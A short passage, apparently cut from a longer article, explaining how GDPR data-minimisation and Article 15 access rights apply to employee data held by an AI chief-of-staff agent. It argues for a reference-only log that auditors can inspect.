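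In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation limits employers to the personal data they need for a stated purpose, and Article 15 lets employees ask for a copy of the data about them. That probably includes what an AI chief of staff has stored about them, such as the note on the engineer. To answer a request, the company must find every such entry without exposing colleagues' private information, which is much easier if the log contains only references to messages stored elsewhere. The auditor could open the full messages when a case requires it, while the leader would see only what the agent had put in her briefing.
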